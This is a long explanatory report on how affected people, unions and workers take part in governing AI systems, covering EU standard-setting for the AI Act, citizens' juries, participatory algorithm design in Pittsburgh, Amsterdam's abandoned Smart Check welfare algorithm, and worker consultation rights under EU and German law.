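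In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely, but defended the confidentiality of the process. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in a letter of 30 April (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the reply had clarified the Commission's role and its efforts at inclusiveness. But she still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open, and asked for a meeting before mid-June.

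Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their standards to meaningful review and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. She publicised this request two days later.

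After an independent investigation, the Ombudsman found no fault in the Commission's supervision. But she judges EU institutions, not CEN and CENELEC, so her finding does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions.

### Publishing affiliations and minutes

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The standards bodies would publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and consultants would declare their clients. The main argument is that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so people should be able to see who wrote them and what interests the authors had. A reader of the minutes could then discount agreement among seven experts with the same employer.

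The Commission objected that the rules for expert groups also require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. An engineer at a company that sells AI systems could not make that declaration, and JTC 21 would lose expertise it needs. But the standards bodies could publish an engineer's employer without excluding the engineer. The mirror committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands already have public membership lists, and many members of JTC 21 advertise their role online. The Commission had also raised privacy with the campaigners, but CEN and CENELEC could publish how many experts each organisation sends without naming anyone.

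The case against publishing minutes and drafts is stronger. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and the Commission argues that disclosing the preparatory material would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. Experts may also be less willing to admit a weakness in their employer's product, or to give up a position, if a competitor can read about it. A short public record of each main disagreement, with the options and the reasons for the choice, would avoid most of these problems and help a housing applicant more than several hundred pages of minutes would.

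Both sides appeal to the Court of Justice's ruling of 5 March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org*. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. EU law lets the Commission withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The Court found such an interest, because harmonised standards have legal effects and people must have free access to the law.

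The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only to cited standards, because drafts have no legal effect and minutes never acquire any. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the principles of openness and transparency behind the ruling should also apply to the drafting. Anjinho pointed out in April that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's interpretation is therefore possible, but the ruling does not establish it.

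By that reading, EN 18286 has been open to requests since October 2026, but getting a copy may take a while. In a case that the European Commission (2025) decided after the ruling, applicants who had asked for other standards in May 2024 had to apply again that November. A group that obtains a standard this way can no longer comment on the draft.

The regulation that the Commission proposed in October 2026 may change some of this. It would include what Adach calls "new transparency and inclusivity requirements". The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan is also to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms. In December, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written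 with two other business associations, welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation.

### Whether participation changes the text

The clearest known change is that the draft of EN 18286 does not use the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had pushed hard to adopt the international standard, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged its concept of risk until it came up in JTC 21. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the experts in JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required.

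This is good evidence that objections in the committee can matter, but weaker evidence that civil society won the argument. The account comes from one anonymous participant and does not name the people who objected. The Commission also objected, and a committee that wants its standard cited can hardly ignore the Commission. Union and consumer experts probably helped, since ETUC and ANEC were active in the working groups, but outsiders cannot separate their influence from the Commission's.

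The same problem arises with smaller changes. ETUC would have had good reason to ask for the draft's example about consulting workers, but outsiders cannot tell who proposed it. Anyone who obtains the draft during an enquiry can later compare it with the final standard to see which words changed. But the committee's discussion of the comments is confidential, so an organisation that asked for a change and got it cannot be sure its comment was the reason.

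The task group on inclusiveness has mainly tried to change who takes part. JTC 21 set it up in January 2023 after a proposal from SBS and ETUC. It meets monthly under a chair from ETUC, joined more recently by a co-chair from ANEC. Commission officials and a few industry representatives also attend. The group's newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers, explains drafts and deadlines to people outside the committee. After the questionnaire, the group proposed ways to make the process more inclusive, but these too are on the internal platform. The group has made JTC 21 easier to follow than most standards committees, which helps people such as union officials decide whether to comment, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a requirement in a standard.

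Delays have since made wider participation harder. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC would use small drafting groups of already active experts to finish late standards. A month later, the newsletter described a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Both measures are understandable after two missed deadlines, but they favour people who can work on a draft full time. A volunteer with one evening a week to spare may find that the group has dealt with her comment before she can explain it.

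### What unions want to keep out of standards

Trade unions take part in this work but believe that some workplace matters should not be standardised at all. ETUC does not object to technical standards as such. Giorgi sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards, because a law containing every detail would be even more complex. She would like standards to specify, for example, who receives the data and who reads the report when an AI system seems to discriminate. But she does not accept that private organisations should decide on fundamental rights.

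Unions apply the same objection to working conditions, which they want to leave to legislation and collective bargaining. For example, a proposed ISO standard on AI in human resources could easily become a standard on how employers should treat their staff, because human resources departments handle hiring, appraisal, promotion and dismissal.

If a tool scores warehouse workers on their speed, a technical standard can require it to measure speed accurately and record how it calculated each score. Whether a manager may dismiss someone for a low score and how many breaks the target allows for are questions about working conditions rather than technical ones. In a negotiation, workers can refuse, ask for something in return or, in many countries, strike. On an ISO committee, a union expert is one of many participants, if the committee includes one at all. An employer that later meets the standard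 could tell its staff that international experts have approved its practice and that there is nothing left to negotiate.

The objection is less convincing for workplaces without a union. A voluntary standard may be the only written commitment that staff can point to, and without one, the employer and the software company will decide by themselves. Nor can a voluntary standard override a law or a collective agreement. The product is also hard to separate from the work, because a standard that fixes how often the tool updates its scores affects how closely managers can watch people. The unions' position is strongest where bargaining already works, since a standard there could weaken a better arrangement. Elsewhere, a standard that covers records, accuracy and access to data, but leaves targets and dismissals open, would give workers some protection without settling what a future union might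 want to negotiate.

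## How affected people deliberate on the use of an AI system

Housing applicants rarely have a union, and they cannot strike. If a housing office wants their considered views on its ranking tool, it has to organise the discussion itself. A common method is the citizens' jury, a panel of perhaps two or three dozen people who question witnesses, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. The Jefferson Center in Minnesota developed this method in the 1970s.

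The organisers of a jury make many choices before it begins, and each can bias the result. In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published criteria for evaluating such panels. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, turned these criteria into a 77-item checklist and tried it on a jury they had held in 2023 about AI in Australian healthcare.

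### How the organisers can steer a panel

Whoever commissions a panel usually chooses the question it considers. The Australian jurors were asked under which circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they were free to answer "none". A housing office that asks a panel how caseworkers should use the ranking has already decided to buy the tool. Vague questions can also take time away from discussing the issues. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* describes an in-person jury that spent time debating what its first question meant, which may be why it discussed the wider social effects in less detail than an online jury did.

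To find the Australian jurors, a recruitment agency picked 6,000 households at random from a postal database. An algorithm then chose 31 of the volunteers so that the panel resembled the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Twenty-eight completed the process. Random selection prevents the organisers from choosing whom to invite, but people still decide whether to reply, and those who distrust official letters probably reply less often. Balancing the panel by age and education corrects only part of this, and the agency did not balance it by opinions about AI.

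Drawing lots among all residents does not produce a panel of affected people. If one resident in 200 applies for emergency housing, a panel of 28 will most likely include no applicants. The office could draw lots among its applicants instead, but then the panel would leave out residents who pay for the service or may need it later. Who sits on the panel affects which problems come up. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six participants mapped who governs a system called Avola, starting from its entry in a public register of algorithms. Staff of civil society organisations asked about complaints channels and technical details, while the other groups added other things that were missing.

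Jurors learn most of what they know about the system from witnesses and briefing papers, so the people who select these have a lot of influence. A company's engineer may explain the tool well but also have a strong incentive to play down its errors. As a safeguard, outsiders can check the material. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries held in 2019 for which an independent panel of three people checked the presentations, questionnaires and planned activities for bias. Under the OECD criteria, jurors should also be able to request further information.

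Facilitators can draw out quiet members or let two confident ones dominate the discussion. They also control how much time jurors have. According to *Can the Development of Orphan Drugs Include Wider Patient Engagement?*, health researchers often shorten juries from the Jefferson Center's four or five days to one or two, typically without giving a reason or reporting the effect. Jurors who meet for a single day have little time to find weaknesses in the witnesses' testimony.

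The organisers also decide how individual views become a recommendation. If jurors vote on three ready-made options, they cannot recommend a fourth. If they must reach consensus, a stubborn minority can weaken the text. The OECD criteria give members the final say over the wording and let dissenters add a minority report, which makes it harder for an organiser to soften an unwelcome conclusion.

After the deliberation, the authority may file the report without acting on it. The Australian jury did well on the checklist overall, with evidence that it met 67 of the 77 items. But the evaluators thought the organisers could have engaged decision-makers better and told jurors more clearly what would happen to the recommendations. The jury also did not publicly report everyone who had influenced its design. These ratings may be generous, because three of the four evaluators had helped to run the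 jury and the fourth worked at the same research centre.

### Accuracy or explanation: Manchester and Coventry, 2019

The two British juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. Each had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. The organisers advertised, mainly on a job website, and chose 36 of 451 applicants to resemble the English population, rather than drawing lots. Unlike the Australian organisers, they also tried to match the range of views on automation in a national survey. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses.

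The jurors considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants and making decisions about offenders. In each case they chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but provided a full explanation of its decisions. System B was as accurate as the expert and could show which factors mattered, though not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but provided no explanation. The jurors voted anonymously after discussing each case.

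| Use | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors thought an accurate result mattered more than knowing how the system had reached it. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where people only need to know that they have won. But rejected job applicants could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted there was a single best person for a job anyway. They debated criminal justice most passionately, and some did not believe software could judge whether a person would reoffend.

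The votes are good evidence that people who have considered the matter do not want the same amount of explanation for every use, but weaker evidence about any particular use. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to reflect real systems, and sometimes a simple model that people can follow is just as accurate as a complex one. The witnesses also differed between cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, but in the other two they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Hearing from a rejected candidate or a former prisoner might have changed some votes.

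Chance also affects the results in groups this small. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. Both juries had the same facilitators and heard the same presentations. If the organisers had held only the Coventry jury, they could have reported a clear public preference that the Manchester jury did not share.

The juries had a better chance of being heard than most, because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped to pay for them and needed the results. The government had asked it to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on guidance for explaining AI decisions. Their interim report, ICO's *Project ExplAIn* (2019), drew on the juries and on discussions with industry. ICO's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*,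 which announced the report, put context first among its themes, and under the final guidance organisations should consider the setting in which they use a system. But the guidance is not a statutory code, as ICO's *Part 2* makes clear, so a hospital or a recruitment firm can choose not to follow it.

### Recent panels on AI in healthcare

Later health panels have mostly addressed policy for a whole health service. In Ireland, IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised a jury of 24 people, who met online and in person between September and December 2024. The public broadcaster RTÉ reported when recruitment opened that any adult living in Ireland could apply. Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system* records a public grant of €59,976, or about €2,500 per juror.

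The jurors cross-examined expert witnesses and made 25 recommendations, which IPPOSI published in February 2025. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes their central demand as strong legislation and regulation. They wanted an independent regulator, a commissioner and a five-year national strategy, and wrote an open letter to the ministers for health and enterprise to ask for them. They weren't hostile to the technology. TechCentral.ie's *Citizens' jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* reports that they endorsed early deployment where the risk is low. The Australian jury reached a similar position, welcoming clinical uses of AI provided that strong governance is in place, according to Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*

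Such conclusions help a minister drafting a law more than a hospital deciding about a particular scanner. Terms like "low risk" and "strong governance" leave most of the difficult choices to somebody else. A minister also doesn't have to reply to an open letter.

In Britain, a public body asked for the advice. The Health Foundation, a charity, held deliberative sessions for a national commission on how to regulate AI in healthcare. In June 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published the findings, along with responses from 760 people and institutions to a call for evidence. Participants in the wider programme wanted regulators to keep checking systems after hospitals start using them, and they expected human oversight. The commission's chair promised that the research would directly influence its recommendations (MHRA, 2026), which gave the sessions a firmer connection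 to a decision than the Irish jury had. But the commission also heard from companies, clinicians and patient groups, so it will be hard to trace a later rule to the public sessions.

Organisers sometimes also use the word "assembly" for a meeting of stakeholders. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day assembly of stakeholders in Edinburgh in spring 2026 called for a statutory test of public benefit before private companies can use Scottish health data. Stakeholders can be well informed after one day because many already know the subject when they arrive, but they also arrive with positions to defend.

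### Designing the rule together

People can also help write the rule that a system applies. This is a form of participatory design, an approach that began in Scandinavia in the 1960s to give workers a say in planning their jobs. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes its use at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens offer it surplus food, a dispatcher picks a charity to receive each donation and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whichever charity was convenient, and a fifth of the charities received 70% of the donations. A fairer distribution might mean longer drives, so the researchers asked the people involved how to balance fairness against driving distance.

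The researchers recruited staff of 412 Food Rescue, volunteers, donors and employees of the receiving charities. They took eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area a charity serves and the weeks since its last donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities and chose which charity in each pair should get the food.

From these choices, a program estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. In the resulting model, a charity's score is

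U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

where each x is the charity's value on one factor and each β is the participant's weight for it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model assumes that their impression of a charity varies randomly around this score. The program looks for the weights that best fit the person's actual choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and then decide which model represented them better. Of the 15 who got that far, ten preferred the learned model and five their own rules.

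For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available charities, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. If there are *m* options, the option in place *k* on a ranking receives *m* − *k* points. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose a dispatcher, a driver and a donor rank a shelter, a food pantry and an after-school club:

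| Option | Dispatcher | Driver | Donor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 1st: 2 points | 3rd: 0 points | 2nd: 1 point | 3 |
| Pantry | 2nd: 1 point | 2nd: 1 point | 1st: 2 points | 4 |
| Club | 3rd: 0 points | 1st: 2 points | 3rd: 0 points | 2 |

Each option is ranked first once, and the pantry wins because nobody ranks it last. This result depends on counting everyone's ranking equally. If the dispatcher's ranking counts three times, the shelter wins with seven points, ahead of the pantry with six and the club with two.

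On average, the Pittsburgh participants gave the organisation's staff 46% of the voting power, the charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. They gave staff the largest share mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. Only three staff members took part, so each had about five times as much weight as an employee of a charity.

The Borda rule assumes that the gap between first and second place means as much as the gap between second and third, and that it means the same for everyone. The driver gives the shelter no points whether they slightly prefer the pantry or know that the shelter has no fridge and would have to throw the food away. The result also depends on which options are listed. If two voters rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the club third, and another ranks the pantry first, the club second and the shelter third, the shelter and the pantry tie with four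 points each. If the club is then removed, the shelter beats the pantry by two points to one, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

The individual models assume that only the factors on the list matter and that their effects add up. When the researchers tested the models on 50 new pairs, agreement with the participants' own choices ranged from 56%, hardly better than chance, to 94%. Participants' answers also depended on how they were asked. One staff member gave priority to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work, but to poverty and income when she wrote rules.

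The researchers ran the combined system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every charity receives the same number of donations and 100 if one charity receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the system. The median trip also shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food went to poorer areas. This suggests that the old inequality came more from habit than from a conflict between equality and efficiency. But this was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and it left out the work of persuading volunteers to make the trips.

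A dispatcher would still make the final choice from the system's top twelve. Nearly all the participants liked this, and one staff member pointed out that no computer would know which charity loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

The people who eat the donated food did not take part, so employees of the charities spoke for them. According to the study, these clients knew little about how the donations worked, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. A housing office could not give missing contact details as a reason for leaving out applicants, since it has their addresses.

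A vote among models also does not determine who runs the system. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar Borda vote could combine AI models from many contributors, but stresses that its experiments were not collective governance, because the researchers assembled and operated everything themselves. Similarly, participants in Pittsburgh influenced how the algorithm ranked charities after the organisation had decided it wanted one.

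### A council that said no: Amsterdam

There is little evidence that deliberation has changed or stopped the deployment of a particular system. The clearest case comes from Amsterdam, where the group that deliberated was a standing advisory council, not a panel drawn by lot. In 2019 the city began to develop Smart Check, an algorithm to identify welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Officials hoped it would wrongly flag fewer people for investigation than caseworkers did.

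In autumn 2021 they presented the plan to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and their advocates. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to variables such as age, and argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers dropped age and some other variables but continued the project. Both the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam and the Pulitzer Center's journalistic investigation *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credit the council with these changes, so its influence on the design is fairly well established.

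The first tests, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight than others. In spring 2023 the city started a pilot with almost 1,600 real applications. According to the overheid.nl register of government algorithms, an employee checked the algorithm's label on each one.

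The city and the journalists disagree about how well the pilot went. The city reported that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists found that it flagged more people than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding the right cases and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Their account is more convincing on bias because the city ran their tests on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, also later cited "enormous bias" when explaining why he had ended the project.

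He stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. By then, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also recommended ending the project. The Participation Council, which no longer exists, had been right to worry about discrimination, and its objections may have made politicians more cautious. But the city had heard its advice 20 months earlier and gone ahead, so the pilot's results and the fear of another scandal are more likely reasons for the decision. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

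### Participation without power

Amsterdam's officials had worked on Smart Check for about two years before they consulted the people it would examine. By then they were deciding how to build the algorithm, and the council's answer on whether to build it at all came too late to be welcome. In its own account, the city nevertheless says that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the development, which readers could easily take to mean that welfare recipients had approved.

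van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, calls this kind of thing "participation-washing". The essay is a polemic, and it accuses companies and governments of collecting criticism, turning it into harmless reports and presenting those reports as proof of accountability. Its most useful point concerns measurement. Organisations count how many people they consulted when they should ask whether those people changed a decision.

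Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) observe in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that marginalised communities often have little power to deal with a technology's harms until after they occur. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects vary widely and share no set of principles. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues note that projects often invite affected groups to take part to help improve an AI system. People who think the system should not exist have little to contribute to such a project.

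Van Geuns proposes the most radical remedy, a binding mandate that would give public oversight boards a legal veto and affected communities a right to halt a deployment. In Amsterdam, a veto would have spared almost 1,600 applicants an experiment with a biased model. It would also have kept the old procedure, under which caseworkers too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the city's analysis showed. The city did that analysis while training the model, so it might never have discovered the caseworkers' bias if it had stopped in March 2022.

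A veto also makes it unclear whom the panel answers to, since voters can remove an alderman but not 28 people drawn by lot. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported the project because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. Officials could say this about almost any group that has had bad experiences with an agency, and those experiences are a good reason to consult the group. Still, a body that represents only recipients can probably judge the harm to them better than it can judge the public money at stake.

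A duty to respond is a more modest remedy. Before acting, the authority would have to publish which recommendations it accepts and explain why it rejects the others. Elected politicians would still make the decision, as Oakland's city council does on surveillance technology. The authority could still give bad reasons, but it could not answer only the easy objections. Removing age from Smart Check addressed one of the Participation Council's complaints, but not the argument that the city should not put every applicant's data through a model to find a few fraudulent claims.

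Payment mainly affects who can attend. The British jurors received £500, or £100 a day, and the food-donation study paid $10 an hour, which may not cover a lost shift and a babysitter. Payment does not give members more power, however, and the money usually comes from the organisation whose plans they are examining. A panel with its own budget for experts, like the New Haven residents who hired their own planners, can check what the company's engineer says.

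People may also refuse to take part. *Power to the People?* counts abstaining as a possible form of participation. The Participation Council stopped engaging with Smart Check after about six months, but the city carried on without the council. Refusal has more effect when the authority needs people's consent, for example if each housing applicant can ask a caseworker to read the file without seeing the ranking. But such applicants might wait longer, and the tool would still affect them by moving others ahead in the queue.

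These remedies all apply after the authority has chosen what to propose. Members of the Participation Council would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the excessive paperwork that recipients face. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply.

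## How workers and professionals share in deployment decisions

Staff who work with an AI tool often have legal rights over its introduction that the people it ranks lack. Depending on the country and the tool, an employer may have to inform staff, consult them or obtain their agreement. Some laws also reserve a decision for a licensed professional, whatever the employer prefers. Most of these rights were meant to protect working conditions, so they suit some problems with AI much better than others.

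### The right to be told

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. An employer that fails to do so risks a fine, according to the law firm Covington's guide to the German rules, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The Digital Omnibus postponed this and other duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

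The duty to give notice covers workers who will be "subject to" the system. It clearly covers caseworkers who are scored by a tool. But a housing office could argue that it need not notify caseworkers about a tool that ranks applicants, because the caseworkers only use it. That argument is weaker if the tool also records how quickly each caseworker closes files.

Another weakness is that the employer has to give notice before using the system, but not before buying it. By then the contract may rule out the changes staff would ask for. CESI, a European confederation of independent trade unions, wants employers to discuss new tools with workers from the outset, ideally on the basis of an impact assessment. Article 26(7) gives workers no right to a reply, but a union that hears about a tool in time can use any stronger rights in national law.

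### Consultation and review on digital platforms

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign their work, set their pay and dismiss them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes beyond requiring notice and gives these workers rights over both the algorithmic system and individual decisions.

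Before a platform introduces a system that monitors workers or helps decide about them, it must tell their representatives which data the system uses, which factors it considers and how much weight the main ones have. It must also consult the representatives on decisions likely to introduce such a system or change it substantially. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice where they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of the system's decisions with the representatives' involvement. The platform can still adopt a system the representatives oppose, so their role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

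Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. This protection is valuable because managers may resent an employee who often reverses the software's suspensions.

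Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a quick review could restore many people's income.

Self-employed couriers have the rights to explanation and human review, but the duty to consult covers only representatives of people with an employment relationship. The directive narrows this gap by presuming such a relationship where the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive doesn't cover caseworkers in a housing office, because the office isn't a digital labour platform.

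Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had completed consultations or published work plans, and a few already had laws that cover parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Denmark and Germany. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*.

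The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. In the meantime, regulators can still enforce older law, as Dutch regulators did in August 2026 when they fined Uber €825 million over automated dismissals of drivers. But a fine comes after the harm and gives drivers no say in choosing the next system.

### The German works council

In Germany, employees of a private firm can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement on certain matters, which is called co-determination. Suppose a private housing charity in Germany wants to introduce the ranking tool.

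Early in its planning, the charity must give the works council full information about the tool, its purpose and its effects on staff, and then consult the council about them. Few councils include anyone who can examine a model, but they can call in an expert at the employer's expense. A council normally has to show that it needs one, although since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council must assess the introduction or use of AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) describes this as a presumption that the employer cannot rebut. The employer and the council still have to agree on details such as the fee.

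Whether the charity also needs the council's consent depends on what the tool does to staff.

| What the employer plans | What the works council can require |
|---|---|
| Any AI system that affects work | Information and consultation before the decision is final |
| A tool that can monitor conduct or performance | An agreement before use |
| Binding rules on how staff use AI | An agreement before the rules apply |
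| AI-based principles for appraising or selecting staff | An agreement before use |
| A major reorganisation because of AI | Negotiations, and a plan to soften the effects on staff |

Monitoring is the most important trigger for co-determination. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, says that a system only has to be theoretically capable of monitoring staff, which brings most workplace AI under co-determination. The housing tool would almost certainly qualify if it logged every override with a name and a time. Auditors want such logs as proof of human oversight, but the logs also give the works council its power over the tool.

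The same trigger limits what the council can demand. German law gives it a say in how software selects employees, but not housing applicants. If the tool treats applicants unfairly but records nothing about staff, the council can raise the problem in consultation but may have no right to withhold consent. Where its consent is needed for the logs, the council can use that to bargain about the ranking, if its members care enough to do so.

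If the employer and works council agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to the staff. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from a Bavarian business association, uses the AI Act's definition of AI and applies to all employees except senior executives. That definition covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, so a points formula that a manager wrote by hand might fall outside the agreement even if it ranked applicants much as an AI system would. IG Metall's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide from the metalworkers' union, goes further, calling for agreements that stop AI from discriminating, monitoring performance or reducing workers' freedom to decide how they do their jobs.

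An agreement at the charity could cover working conditions that a product standard leaves out. It could let caseworkers depart from the ranking without a manager's approval, bar managers from using override rates in appraisals, guarantee a minimum time per file and require new talks before a major update.

If the talks fail, either side can turn to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The chair abstains from the first vote and, if there is a tie, casts the deciding vote in a second round. On matters of co-determination, the committee's ruling takes the place of an agreement and can settle whether and on what terms the charity may use the tool. A works council can therefore delay a system for months but cannot block it permanently.

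If an employer deploys a tool without involving the council, a court can stop its use until the procedure is complete. According to Covington, the court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. A council elected after the tool is deployed can still claim its rights over the tool's continued use.

A public housing office would come under different legislation. Its staff elect a staff council, which also has rights over monitoring technology, but the federal law on staff councils has no special rules on AI, so a council that wants an outside expert can't rely on the 2021 presumption. Some observers have called for an amendment.

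### ChatGPT in Hamburg

A Hamburg labour court decision of 16 January 2024 shows how an employer can stay outside these rules. A global medical technology manufacturer had allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools at work, voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the works council sought an interim injunction against both the use of the tools and the publication of the guidelines.

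The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under the provisions on workplace conduct, monitoring or health and safety, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court had no reason to see a risk of surveillance because employees used a browser voluntarily, through their own accounts.

This reasoning would not apply to a system that the employer buys and requires staff to use. But it gives employers a reason to prefer that staff use private accounts. A company account with proper security can trigger co-determination by giving the employer access to usage data. Private accounts avoid this, but they leave employees to decide what confidential information to paste in. If a caseworker summarises an applicant's file in her own ChatGPT account, the employer can monitor neither her use of the tool nor what happens to the applicant's data.

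Employers want to narrow the rules further. Südwesttextil proposes limits on co-determination over AI and changes to the rule on experts. In September 2026 dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported that employers wanted to restrict and speed up works councils' participation in certain cases. The next day Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) reported the union's reply that the councils should be strengthened. The governing coalition wants companies to be able to introduce AI more quickly while respecting co-determination, and expects unions and employers to develop proposals. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the two sides agreed on a paper about AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of co-determination.

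### Bargaining over the design of work

Unions can also negotiate about technology where the law does not require an employer to share the decision, as Scandinavian unions did early on. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) dates participatory design to union projects of the 1970s, somewhat later than the food-donation study does. In Norway, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could study planned systems for themselves. The project led to agreements that gave workers information about new computer systems and let them elect their own representatives on data questions.

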